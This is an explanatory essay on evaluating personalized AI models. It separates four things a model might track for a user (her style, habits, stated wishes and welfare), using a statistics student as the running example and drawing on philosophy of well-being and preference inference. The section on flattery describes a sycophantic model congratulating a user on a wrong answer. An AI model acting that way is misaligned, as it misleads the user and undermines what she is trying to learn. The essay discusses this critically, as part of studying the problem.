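# Telling whether a personalized model serves a user or merely mimics them

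## How a model is fitted to one person, and four things it might be tracking

Personalizing a language model means using information about a person to change the model's output for them. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. Most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. A chatbot with no information about its users will give a retired nurse and a first-year undergraduate much the same answer to the same question. Researchers use this generic model as the baseline to find out what personalization adds.

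Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, describe personalization as a standard feature of AI services that hundreds of millions of people use. It is less clear what it means for a model to have adapted to a user. It may have picked up how she writes, what she usually chooses, what she says she wants, or what she would want if she thought it over. The model's replies may feel personal to her in all four cases, but some are only mimicry, which means reproducing a user's style, opinions or habitual choices without regard to whether this helps her.

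### Three ways of fitting a model to a person

The simplest method is for a developer to put a description of the user, her profile, in the system prompt, a block of text that the model processes before the conversation and that the user normally never sees. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, did this for one group in a five-day study of relationship advice. Participants filled in a survey about their lives, hobbies and personality, which took a median of 26 minutes. Another model turned the answers into a short persona in plain language, so a score of 4 out of 5 might become "often stays on task". The chatbot received the persona and some guidance on tailoring its replies, but was not trained on the participants' data.

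Profiles can be much thinner or richer than that. Kirk and colleagues tried one version with little more than age, gender and employment status, and another that added a summary, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, of the person's self-description, past conversations and ratings. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues warn in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) that demographic profiles risk stereotype and caricature. Whatever the profile contains, this method doesn't optimize anything for the individual. How the model uses the description depends on its general training and the developer's instructions, and those instructions can explicitly ask for imitation. One sample prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instructs the model to at least match the user's known communication style when no stored fact is relevant to the question.

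With memory, the system writes the profile automatically. In another arm of the relationship-advice study, the system summarized each participant's sessions at the end of the day and added the running summary to the next day's prompt. Commercial systems do something similar on a larger scale. When ChatGPT's memory appeared in April 2024, it mostly saved facts in response to a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. Since April 2025, a background process has also composed memories from past chats, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a stronger version. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists other possible sources, including files and connected apps such as Gmail. It also distinguishes memory from custom instructions, which users write deliberately to guide the chatbot. Much of what is stored in memory is information people mentioned while asking for something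 else.

Memory systems do have targets. OpenAI evaluates whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows preferences (a vegetarian should get vegetarian recipes) and keeps up with the passage of time. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites company figures showing that factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. These scores measure whether the model correctly uses what the user has disclosed, and a model could score perfectly without leaving the user any better off.

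The remaining method is training. Developers of ordinary chatbots already train on human ratings, usually through a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that most pipelines learn a single reward model for everybody. A personalized reward model also takes in one user's own past comparisons. Kirk and colleagues instead started from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbot answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". For each person they learned a short string of numbers that represents that user and goes in front of the prompt. They trained it together with the model on an objective that favours the answers the person had preferred. This training does optimize for the individual, but the target is her rating, which she gives on reading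 the answer and before she has done anything with it.

Some personal training uses records of behaviour instead of ratings. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes a small add-on (an adapter) trained on a user's earlier records and tested on her latest ones. On movie tagging, it raised accuracy by 12.7 points, from 0.361 to 0.488, while an adapter trained on another user's history added only 1.2 points. (If every user counts equally, the gains shrink to 3.0 and 1.0.) Most of the improvement therefore came from the user's own history. But the score measured only how well the adapter reproduced what she had done, not whether she would be glad of the tags.

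Training a model on one person takes a lot of their data and risks overfitting to their patterns, according to Ziems and colleagues. Deployed systems typically put the user's context in the prompt instead, so for most people "the model knows me" means the model has some text about them.

### One student, four models

Ziems and colleagues mention a learner who keeps asking for direct answers. Suppose she is a student taking her first statistics course. She types in fragments, without greetings or capitals. Nearly all her messages over the term have asked for finished answers to problems. On a settings page with a field for what she wants from the chatbot, she writes that she wants to be able to solve the problems alone.

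One evening she sends "n=25, mean 497, sd 10. test mu=500 at 5%". She is asking whether the true average weight of bags of flour could still be 500 grams, given that 25 bags average 497 grams with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 10/√25 = 2, so the test statistic is t = (497 − 500)/2 = −1.5. This is within the cut-off of about ±2.06, so she should not reject 500. We can imagine four models that each track one thing about her perfectly.

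A model that tracks her **style** replies with something like "t = -1.5, cutoff 2.06, don't reject". This is the generic model's content written in her style. Style can be a real preference. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found in the PRISM data that people who asked for shorter answers in written feedback also gave length less weight in their ratings, even in later conversations. But this student has never asked for short answers, and her typing in fragments is weak evidence that she likes to read them.

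A model that tracks her **habitual choices** writes out the whole answer, including the hypotheses, calculation and conclusion, ready to hand in. Judging by her choices, she clearly prefers this. Economists call a preference inferred from what someone does a revealed preference.

The model that tracks her **stated wishes** withholds the answer and asks her for the standard error, because she has said she wants to do this herself. Stated wishes are the preferences a person reports when asked.

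The model that tracks her **reflective preferences or welfare** will probably ask a question too, but its choice of question and how long it keeps asking depend on her situation. If she divided by the standard deviation last week where she needed the standard error, it might ask about that. If she has been stuck on the step for twenty minutes, it shows her the step and gives her a fresh problem. A reflective preference is one a person would hold, and stand by, after adequate information and thought. Welfare is how well her life goes, and theories differ on whether that depends on preferences, experience or objective goods. Reflective preferences and welfare can also conflict, but for this student on this evening they favor the same response.

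Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) separates six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, her revealed preferences, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her interest or well-being, and values. Style is not on the list because it concerns how a system answers more than what it is trying to achieve. The list also helps separate two things the student has told the chatbot. Her message is an instruction to run a test, and her note on the settings page is a standing wish about what such help is for.

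*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, accepts reliance on the model where a person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. The document treats the case differently when a person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, as the student has. It describes what Anthropic is aiming for and is not evidence of what its models do.

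There is some reason to think the conflict between her habit and her wish is realistic. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems with an AI assistant, then removed it without warning. In their second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers directly. This group then solved 65% of the unaided problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for a control group that never had the assistant. People chose how to use the assistant, so those gaps may partly reflect who they were, although the groups had looked alike on a pretest. The randomized comparison between everyone with the assistant and everyone without it shows a smaller difference, 71% against 77%, after a session of about fifteen minutes.

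Some people also disapprove of their own habits when they see them laid out. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) showed 52 people an analysis of their own chat logs. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 said the change they would make was to rely on it less for personal judgements and decisions. But 25 said their use was about right, so it would be a mistake to assume every habit is a lapse.

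The student also might not notice which kind of help was working. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports a tutoring experiment in which learners rated explanations of the correct answer as more effective than the answer alone, but the explanations did not reliably improve their learning. Socratic tutoring, in which the model asks the learner questions, took more time, and the learners used that time well.

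### Most requests cannot tell the models apart

The flour problem is unusual because the four models answer it differently. They would answer much of what the student types in a week the same way.

| What she needs | Style | Habitual choices | Stated wishes | Reflective preferences or welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of "df" | Degrees of freedom | Degrees of freedom | Degrees of freedom | Degrees of freedom |
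| A test for two means with unequal variances | Welch's t-test | Welch's t-test | Welch's t-test | Welch's t-test |
| A practice problem | Finished answer, in fragments | Finished answer, written out | Hint | Hint, aimed at her usual mistake |
| The same calculation for a report due in ten minutes, once she has mastered the method | Finished answer, in fragments | Finished answer, written out | Hint | Finished answer |

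All four models would get full marks on a test made up of requests like the top two, which would show only that they know some statistics. The practice problem separates the model that follows her habits from the one that follows her stated wishes, but a hint there could come from a model that applies her words mechanically or from one that is sensitive to what she needs. Distinguishing those two takes a case like the report with the deadline. (She could update her instructions, but people with ten minutes left often don't.) The deadline case isn't enough on its own either, because the finished answer that serves her is also what pure habit would produce. The evidence is the pattern of responses across cases chosen because the targets call for different answers. Her past behaviour alone is not enough to determine which target is the right one, for reasons that the theory of preference inference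 makes precise.

Imitation can serve the user. Someone who asks a model to draft her emails wants them to sound like her, so a draft in the model's generic voice is worse. *PERSA* (2026) trains a model to write feedback on students' work in a particular professor's style. This serves the professor, but it may not serve the students, who have to learn from the feedback. Even with emails, copying the user's style isn't always enough. A user who tends to send angry replies at midnight may want the draft in her own tone and also be grateful the next morning that the model suggested waiting.

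### Flattery, and models in place of people

Suppose the student works the flour problem herself, divides by 10 where she should have divided by 2, and says she's pretty sure that t is −0.3. A model that congratulates her is being sycophantic, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. It fails both her stated wish and her reflective one, though it might still fit her habits if she has always rated agreeable answers higher. Ziems and colleagues take it as well established that training on human preferences can make sycophancy worse.

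Asking people whether an answer served them is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. Cheng and colleagues built one to label whether a reply made a judgement or decision on the user's behalf, and checked it against two human annotators. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.72 with each other, and 0.64 and 0.66 with the judge. That agreement is respectable, but a reader can answer this question from the text alone. Whether a hint was right for a particular student at a particular moment depends on facts about her that may not be in the text.

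A simulated user is a language model instructed to act and judge as a particular person would. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants so that they could compare the imitation with the real person. Other researchers invent the people. One of the simulated students in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) is a lost first-year who isn't helped by finished examples and needs someone to ask her for the next line before writing it. She resembles the student with the flour problem, but her instructions already state what helps her, which would have to be discovered with a real student. In the benchmark *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o plays both the user and the judge, so a high score means that a model has satisfied GPT-4o's version of a person.

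## What would count as serving a person: preferences, reflection and welfare

To score a model on whether it serves someone, a researcher needs an account of what makes that person better off. Theories of welfare try to give one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts them into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that AI researchers have mostly built on preferences, sometimes without stating the assumption.

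### Getting what one actually wants

On the simplest desire theory, a person is better off whenever something she wants happens, and the more she wanted it, the more she benefits. Economists took up the idea partly because revealed preferences are easier to measure than pleasure. John Harsanyi, quoted in Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), thought that in deciding what is good for someone "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". A chatbot would seem to meet this standard if people kept choosing its answers over the alternatives.

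Heathwood's cherry pie example shows why that isn't enough. A man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become severely allergic to cherries. This looks like a counterexample to the theory, since getting what he wants will harm him. Heathwood replies that eating the pie is good for him in itself but frustrates many of his later desires, such as not to feel sick and to go on a hike. The theory can therefore count eating the pie as bad for him overall by appealing only to his actual desires. For a chatbot, even the least demanding standard thus requires more than a rating given when the user reads the answer. Someone would have to find out how the answer affected the user's other desires.

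A person's choices are also ambiguous evidence of what they want. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo discusses Jill, who would love wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. He says she has a genuine preference for wine, which rests on real attraction, and a behavioural preference for water, which she chose with everything taken into account. He argues that people's choices reflect their behavioural preferences, while their welfare is tied to their genuine ones. If he is right, a chat log mainly records behavioural preferences, which matter less for welfare. A student who asks for a finished answer at midnight may be no more attracted to it than a patient is to a dental appointment. To find out, a researcher could look at what she chooses and also at the usual signs of attraction, such as whether she takes pleasure in the prospect of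 a finished answer and whether it draws her attention.

### What a better-informed self would advise

Since people often want things out of ignorance, many philosophers have moved from actual desires to informed ones. Peter Railton gives an influential version in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines an idealized version of a person A, called A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination and faultless reasoning about means and ends. A's interests are what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual position. Something is good for A if it would satisfy one of these interests.

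The question is what A+ would want for A, because the two may need different things. For example, A may need a great deal more information, while A+ has no use for any. Heathwood relays a similar point from the philosopher James Griffin. Griffin might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but giving it to him before he has acquired the taste would not benefit him.

Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he can't tell by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a perfectly informed version of him, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them, so a researcher can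 look for those facts without having to simulate the advisor.

The objections concern whether such an advisor could exist and why anyone should listen to him. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. To rank whole lives, an advisor has to know what each would be like from the inside. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a forum summary of the argument, Sobel considers an advisor who lives the lives one after another and an advisor who forgets each life before starting the next. For the first advisor, having lived the earlier lives changes what the later ones are like. Forgetting avoids this, but judgements made from within different lives may conflict, with nothing to settle which is right. One reply in the literature is that a rough ranking would do, since people manage with rough rankings of far simpler things, such as ice cream.

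Norlin (1995) reviews two further objections from Connie Rosati. The first is that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and she may not care what her advisor thinks. For example, the advisor needs empathy to understand how much it hurts the person's friends when she points out their faults. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants. The second is that the advisor may not be coherent. Anyone able to appreciate fully both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left with which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown the advisor to be puzzling rather than impossible, and that her arguments count only against *full* information. Rosati might accept an account based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing.

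Heathwood adds that an advisor might despise his ignorant former self and wish him ill. Requiring the advisor to want only what is good for the person makes the account circular, because "good for the person" is what the account is supposed to explain.

David Enoch asks why a desire theorist should improve people's desires. We put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to match, but if wanting things is what makes them good, there seems to be nothing for better-informed wants to match. Sobel (2009) defends informed desires against this objection in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. In a taste test, people cleanse their palates between ice creams to find out what each is like, and the test doesn't presuppose a correct favourite. It is sensible to brief chatbot users in the same way, so that they learn what each kind of help is like and what it leads to, without arguments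 for one of them.

Most of these difficulties arise in comparing whole lives, which a study of help with statistics does not have to do. Railton thinks there are fairly definite answers about how someone's desires would change if her beliefs changed in a limited way. A researcher could let a student try both finished answers and hints, show her how well she did alone after each, and then ask which she would want from the model the next time she is stuck. A model approximately meets the informed standard if it gives her what she picks.

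The approximation is imperfect. Railton warns that informing people can disturb the interests one is trying to measure, much as asking about preferences affects them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) give the well-known example of people viewing a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent mortality rate. Briefings on "time saved" and "dependence" might likewise produce different reflective preferences, so a study needs more than one wording.

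The other weakness is that reflection is supposed to correct more than ignorance. *On the limits of idealized values* describes two men whom more facts wouldn't help. One knows that the price of his new piano would save several lives, but would have to imagine it more vividly before he gave the money away. The other is trapped by a boulder and can't bring himself to cut off his hand to survive, though he would want himself to do it if he could step back.

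### Wanting to want it

Sometimes a person objects to her own desire without learning anything new. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of the will distinguishes first-order desires, for things or actions, from second-order desires, about which desires to have and act on. An addict may want the drug but also want not to act on that desire. The student who keeps requesting finished answers may also wish she didn't.

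Derek Parfit's thought experiment, which Heathwood retells, shows why a desire theorist might need this distinction. Parfit offers to inject you with a drug that gives you a powerful craving for another dose every morning, and to supply the doses for life. If each satisfied desire adds to your welfare, the offer makes you better off, yet few people would accept it. One remedy is to count only the desires that a person wants to have. A model would meet this standard if it acted on the desires its user endorses. To identify them, one could ask her whether she would keep a habit if she could easily drop it. The study that showed people an analysis of their own chat logs came close to asking this.

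Heathwood objects that the remedy leaves out too many people. Some live in the moment and never form attitudes about their own desires, but that doesn't make their lives worthless. It is also unclear why a second-order desire should take priority. Sobel mentions Michael Smith's argument that, if desires are what give us reasons, nothing favours a second-order desire over a stronger first-order one. A student might want an AI's help but wish she didn't, only because a friend has told her that using AI is cheating. Her wish not to want help could then be less informed than her desire for it.

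A related remedy gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole. The addict in Parfit's example prefers, overall, not to lead an addict's life. But not everyone has such desires, and it isn't obvious that they should always override what one wants on a given day.

### Pleasure, knowledge and friendship

For a hedonist, the student's request and the wish behind it matter only through their effect on how the student feels. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, and the modern equivalent would be to ask people how they feel at intervals over weeks or months. The length of time matters because a model that congratulates the student on a wrong test statistic makes them feel good that evening, but perhaps bad when the grades come out.

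Suppose, though, that the student never finds out that her tutor's flattery misled her. Robert Nozick's experience machine would give a person any experience she wanted, such as that of writing a great novel, without her knowing that it wasn't real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because we want to do things and not only to have the experience of doing them. A flattering tutor is similar on a small scale, because the student wants to be able to run a test and it gives her the feeling that she can. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure from life when they care about real accomplishment, so our horror of the machine is itself useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this reply seriously and warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the example.

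Objective-list theorists have the most direct evidence. If knowledge is good for the student, a researcher can test what she can do alone and need not ask whether she liked the lesson. What belongs on the list is harder to establish, since the only method is reflective judgement. A researcher who makes exam scores the main outcome of a trial has already assumed, perhaps without noticing, that what the exam measures belongs on the list.

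Critics find these theories elitist, because they imply that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Some philosophers therefore combine the theories, so that knowledge or friendship benefits a person only when she also enjoys or wants it. A study using the combined standard would need to record both the test score and the student's attitude to it.

Informed-desire and objective-list theorists disagree about John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all about her options and still wants, above all, to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Informed-desire theorists accept that this life is best for her, while objective-list theorists conclude that something besides desire must matter. Similarly, a chatbot user might understand exactly what a companion app is and what he is giving up for it, and still prefer it to seeing friends. Because the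 two theories disagree about such cases, more information about him will not tell a researcher whether the app serves him.

### Wants that adapt to circumstances

People who can't get what they want sometimes stop wanting it. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made these adaptive preferences a standard problem for desire theories, because someone with very little may come to want very little and so have everything she wants. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) raises the same worry about training AI on preferences that people formed under constraint.

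More information can resolve some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan raised to be a monk, who is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what either life would be like and chooses to stay. A month of working in the garden might change his mind. Other cases are harder to resolve this way. Suppose our student fails two midterms, decides she isn't a maths person, and changes her note on the settings page to "just give me the answers". Her stated wish now matches her habit, and she may feel relieved. She may also fully understand how getting finished answers affects her learning.

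People can abandon an ambition for reasons other than adaptation. Heathwood imagines planning for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, then losing interest as the day approaches. It seems right to follow the newer desire. The student's case would differ if her wish to learn changed with her options. If two weeks of effective tutoring revive that wish, she probably lost it because of the midterms. This evidence is imperfect, because the tutoring might have created a new wish instead of restoring the old one.

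### Whether there is an inner preference to recover

Economists encountered these problems when experiments showed that people's choices shift with seemingly irrelevant features of the situation, such as which dish is at the front of a cafeteria counter. Li describes two experiments in which about half of the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. If a person picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front, an economist can't infer her welfare from her choices alone.

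In their work on "nudges", Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose arranging choices so that people end up better off "as judged by themselves". Fanciullo places them among those who look for latent preferences, the preferences people would act on if they were perfectly rational.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel stay closer to observed behaviour. They set aside choices where there is evidence that the chooser misunderstood her options or that her decision-making went wrong. In the remaining situations, *x* counts as better for her than *y* only if she never chooses *y* when both are available. If she sometimes chooses each, the method leaves them unranked. If filling in the settings page counts as a choice, the student chose hints when she was setting a general rule and finished answers when she had a problem in front of her. Unless one of those choices is set aside as a mistake, the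 method does not rank hints against finished answers.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize the search for latent preferences, which they call preference purification because it treats actual choices as true preferences contaminated by error. They argue that this approach assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that there is no good psychological reason to believe in one. Even if the diner in the cafeteria knew every fact about cake and fruit and reasoned perfectly, the dish at the front might still tempt her more. Reasoning can correct a false belief about calories without necessarily producing a fixed ranking of desserts. However, not all economists who rely on preferences are committed to the inner agent. In *On the Econ within*, their reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues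 acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticize.

Their objection is serious for anyone who wants to score a model by how well it matches a user's "real" preference, but it can be tested for particular people and questions. If the student gives the same answer in the morning and at midnight, under two wordings of the briefing and after trying both kinds of help, she has a stable preference for a model to follow. If her answer keeps changing, she has no stable preference between the two for a model to get wrong, and the researcher has to use a different standard.

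### Judging the assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose one such standard. They still see a use for preferences in narrow settings, where they think people are willing to trade one value against another and a single score can represent the result. Their examples include buying groceries and maths homework, where someone might weigh correctness against verbosity. But when someone judges one solution better than another, she is judging how good it is as a solution, not what is good for her overall. A model that learns from such judgements is unlikely to generalize to other parts of her life.

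An assistant that helps someone for years also has to deal with changes in what she wants. If she has merely learned more, the assistant can aim at her informed preferences. But people also drift, adapt to bad circumstances or deliberately take up a new way of life, and then their later preferences may be no better informed than their earlier ones. An assistant that serves whatever she wants now has a reason to steer what she wants, and averaging over her past and future selves requires deciding how much each should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences alone aren't enough to determine how to assist her.

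They would instead align a general-purpose assistant with the "normative ideal" of a good assistant, meaning the standards for doing that job well. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a user wants, or that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. When her options are difficult to compare, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know the answer. It understands the values behind her requests, which can take priority over the requests themselves, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people. The assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but it treats them as information for doing the job.

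Developers already do something similar to this proposal when they ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these ratings are judgements against a standard, whatever developers call them.

A researcher could check part of this standard from transcripts, such as whether the model admits to being unsure or lays out the options in a hard case. Only the user can confirm whether it has understood her values, and Li's discussion of "thick" values, which carry reasons and descriptive content, suggests asking her why she prefers an answer as well as which one she prefers. The proposal is incomplete in two ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to decide what a good assistant is, so two panels of judges might disagree about the same reply. Also, a tutor can do everything a good tutor should and still have a student who learns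 nothing, so a standard for the model's conduct can't replace a measure of how the user fared.

### The charge of paternalism

All of these alternatives to actual choice give somebody else a say in what is good for the user, often a company that profits from her use of the product. Thoma (2020), discussing Robert Sugden's work, credits the orthodox approach in welfare economics with humility about other people's subjective interests. An economist who goes by people's choices doesn't have to claim to know better than they do.

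Railton partly agrees. He predicts that people will ordinarily judge their own interests better than third parties do, because they learn from how things turn out. In the rest of his story, Lonnie drinks the milk, feels worse, and then buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar. He recovers, and after more trips like this he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad, without knowing why. But Railton also thinks that this kind of learning is unreliable, and that people can live a normal life without recognizing some of their most basic interests. Such learning should work best when the consequences are quick and easy to trace. A user soon finds out whether a drafted email sounds like her, so it is reasonable for a model to defer to her on style. If the model gives her finished answers for a whole term, however, she may not find out how this has affected her learning until the exam.

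Defenders of the richer standards can also separate measuring someone's welfare from acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can hold a highly elitist theory of what is good for people and still oppose all paternalistic interference. Defenders can also count autonomy as one of those goods. A researcher can therefore test whether the student learned anything without wanting a chatbot that refuses to answer her.

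It is also hard to accuse the model of paternalism in her case. She asked for the answer, but her note asked for help in solving problems alone, so the model has to go against one of her requests. Withholding the answer would be much more clearly paternalistic if she had never written the note. How the model departs from a request matters too. Asking whether she wants to try the problem first, or giving a hint with the answer one click away, leaves the decision with her.

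Sugden instead proposes valuing people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, without judging what they should want. A button for switching between hints and answers would do well by that standard. But the user may have written the note because she doesn't trust herself with such a button, in which case adding it would undo the help she asked for.

### The verdicts on one student

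The table shows how the standards apply to two versions of the student. The first has sent the flour problem and still has her original note on the settings page. The second has failed her midterms and changed the note to ask for answers.

| Standard | Evidence that a model meets it | Original note | Changed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual desires | Choices and ratings, plus what happens to her other wants | Her desires conflict | Finished answer |
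| Informed self | Her wish once she has tried both and seen the results | Probably a hint | Unclear until she has tried both |
| Second-order desires | Whether she would keep the habit | Hint | Finished answer, if she no longer minds the habit |
| Hedonism | How she feels over the whole term | Whichever leaves her happier | Whichever leaves her happier |
| Objective list, including knowledge | What she can do alone | Hint | Hint |
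| Choices with mistakes removed | Never choosing the alternative | No ranking | Finished answer, if her old note was a mistake |
| Good assistant | Conduct, judged by agreed norms | Hint, or a question about what she wants | Finished answer, perhaps with an offer of another approach |

With the original note, several standards favour a hint, for different reasons, and none clearly favours the finished answer. The standards also largely agree on giving the finished answer when she has mastered the method and has a report due in ten minutes, because a hint would teach her nothing more and she would be unlikely to want one. Nearly all of them favour correcting her when she gets the test statistic wrong, although a hedonist would have to justify this by how she will feel later. Researchers can use cases like these without first settling what welfare is.

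The changed note is different because a model that gives her the answer satisfies her present wishes but may leave her knowing less than she could have. A model that presses hints on her may teach her more, but it goes against those wishes. Anyone who includes this case in a test has to state beforehand which standard the score represents, because the same reply will pass on one and fail on another.

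## Why a person's behaviour cannot settle what they want

Suppose a researcher judges a chatbot by whether it gives the student what she wants, leaving aside her lapses. The researcher then has to work out which of the student's choices were lapses. Even a complete log of everything she has typed can't settle this, because each choice reflects both what she was aiming for and how well she pursued it, and nothing in the log separates the two.

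### Any goal fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants to take it. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The result is a policy π = p(R), which specifies what the person does in every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring R from observed behaviour, and researchers usually assume that people choose the best action, with some random noise.

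Without some assumption about the planner, which turns a person's reward function into behaviour, every reward function fits what the person does. This is because any reward function R can be paired with a planner p that ignores R and always outputs the person's actual policy π. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Caution doesn't help much either, because whatever an assistant does, under some reward function it falls short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

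A planner that ignores its owner's wants is an absurd explanation of anybody, so it is natural to ask for the simplest explanation instead. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates an explanation (its Kolmogorov complexity). A program that generates both p and R can also generate π, by applying one to the other, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

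- The student wants nothing, and her planner just produces whatever she does.
- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner picks the action she wants most.
- She hates everything she does, and her planner picks the action she hates most.

A friend might say instead that she wants to learn statistics but gives in when she's tired. That explanation is longer because it has to include how much tiredness affects her, and when. People will also pay more or less for goods after thinking about irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would need thousands of details like this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case, but they state it as a conjecture and do not prove it.

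They also give a simpler argument that even the friend's explanation has a rival. Reversing the signs produces an explanation in which the student wants *not* to learn and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants. It predicts the same behaviour, and its program needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so a researcher can't use simplicity to tell whether learning is good or bad for her.

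A similar ambiguity exists in physics, but it doesn't undermine physicists' predictions. Physicists split what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and someone could invent short, absurd splits that give the same predictions. A physicist who only wants predictions can ignore them. An assistant can't ignore the ambiguity, because it has to decide what to do for the student, and explanations that predict the same behaviour can recommend opposite kinds of help.

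People can judge each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his confident manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. We could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would still be assuming that she wants the same thing both times and acts sensibly on what she knows.

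### Two accounts of the same 80%

The ambiguity doesn't depend on absurd planners. Suppose that each evening the student can ask for a finished answer or a hint, and she asks for the finished answer 80% of the time. The logit model, a standard model of noisy choice, gives the probability of choosing the answer as

P = 1/(1 + e^−d),

where d is the net pull towards the answer, in units set by how random her choices are. Solving for d gives the log-odds, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386.

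On the liking account, she values the finished answer 1.386 more than the hint. On the temptation account, she values it 1 *less*, but with the problem in front of her she also feels a temptation of 2.386 towards it, and −1 + 2.386 = 1.386. Both accounts fit the data equally well, however many evenings the researcher records. So does any other account on which she values the answer v more than the hint and feels a temptation of 1.386 − v. But the chatbot should give her the answer if the liking account is right and the hint if the temptation account is right.

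A researcher could separate the two accounts by having her choose the day before and holding her to that choice. If she feels no temptation then, only the value affects what she chooses. The liking account still predicts 80%, while the temptation account predicts 1/(1 + e^1), or about 27%.

| Account | Value | Temptation in the evening | Evening choice | Day-before choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 1.386 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
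| Temptation, gone the day before | −1 | 2.386 | 80% | 27% |
| Temptation, half as strong the day before | −1 | 2.386 | 80% | 55% |

The bottom row shows how the test can mislead. If she already dreads tomorrow's problem set, she feels some of the temptation when she chooses, and a result of 55% looks like a mild liking for finished answers. If she feels all of it, she chooses the finished answer 80% of the time, the same rate the liking account predicts.

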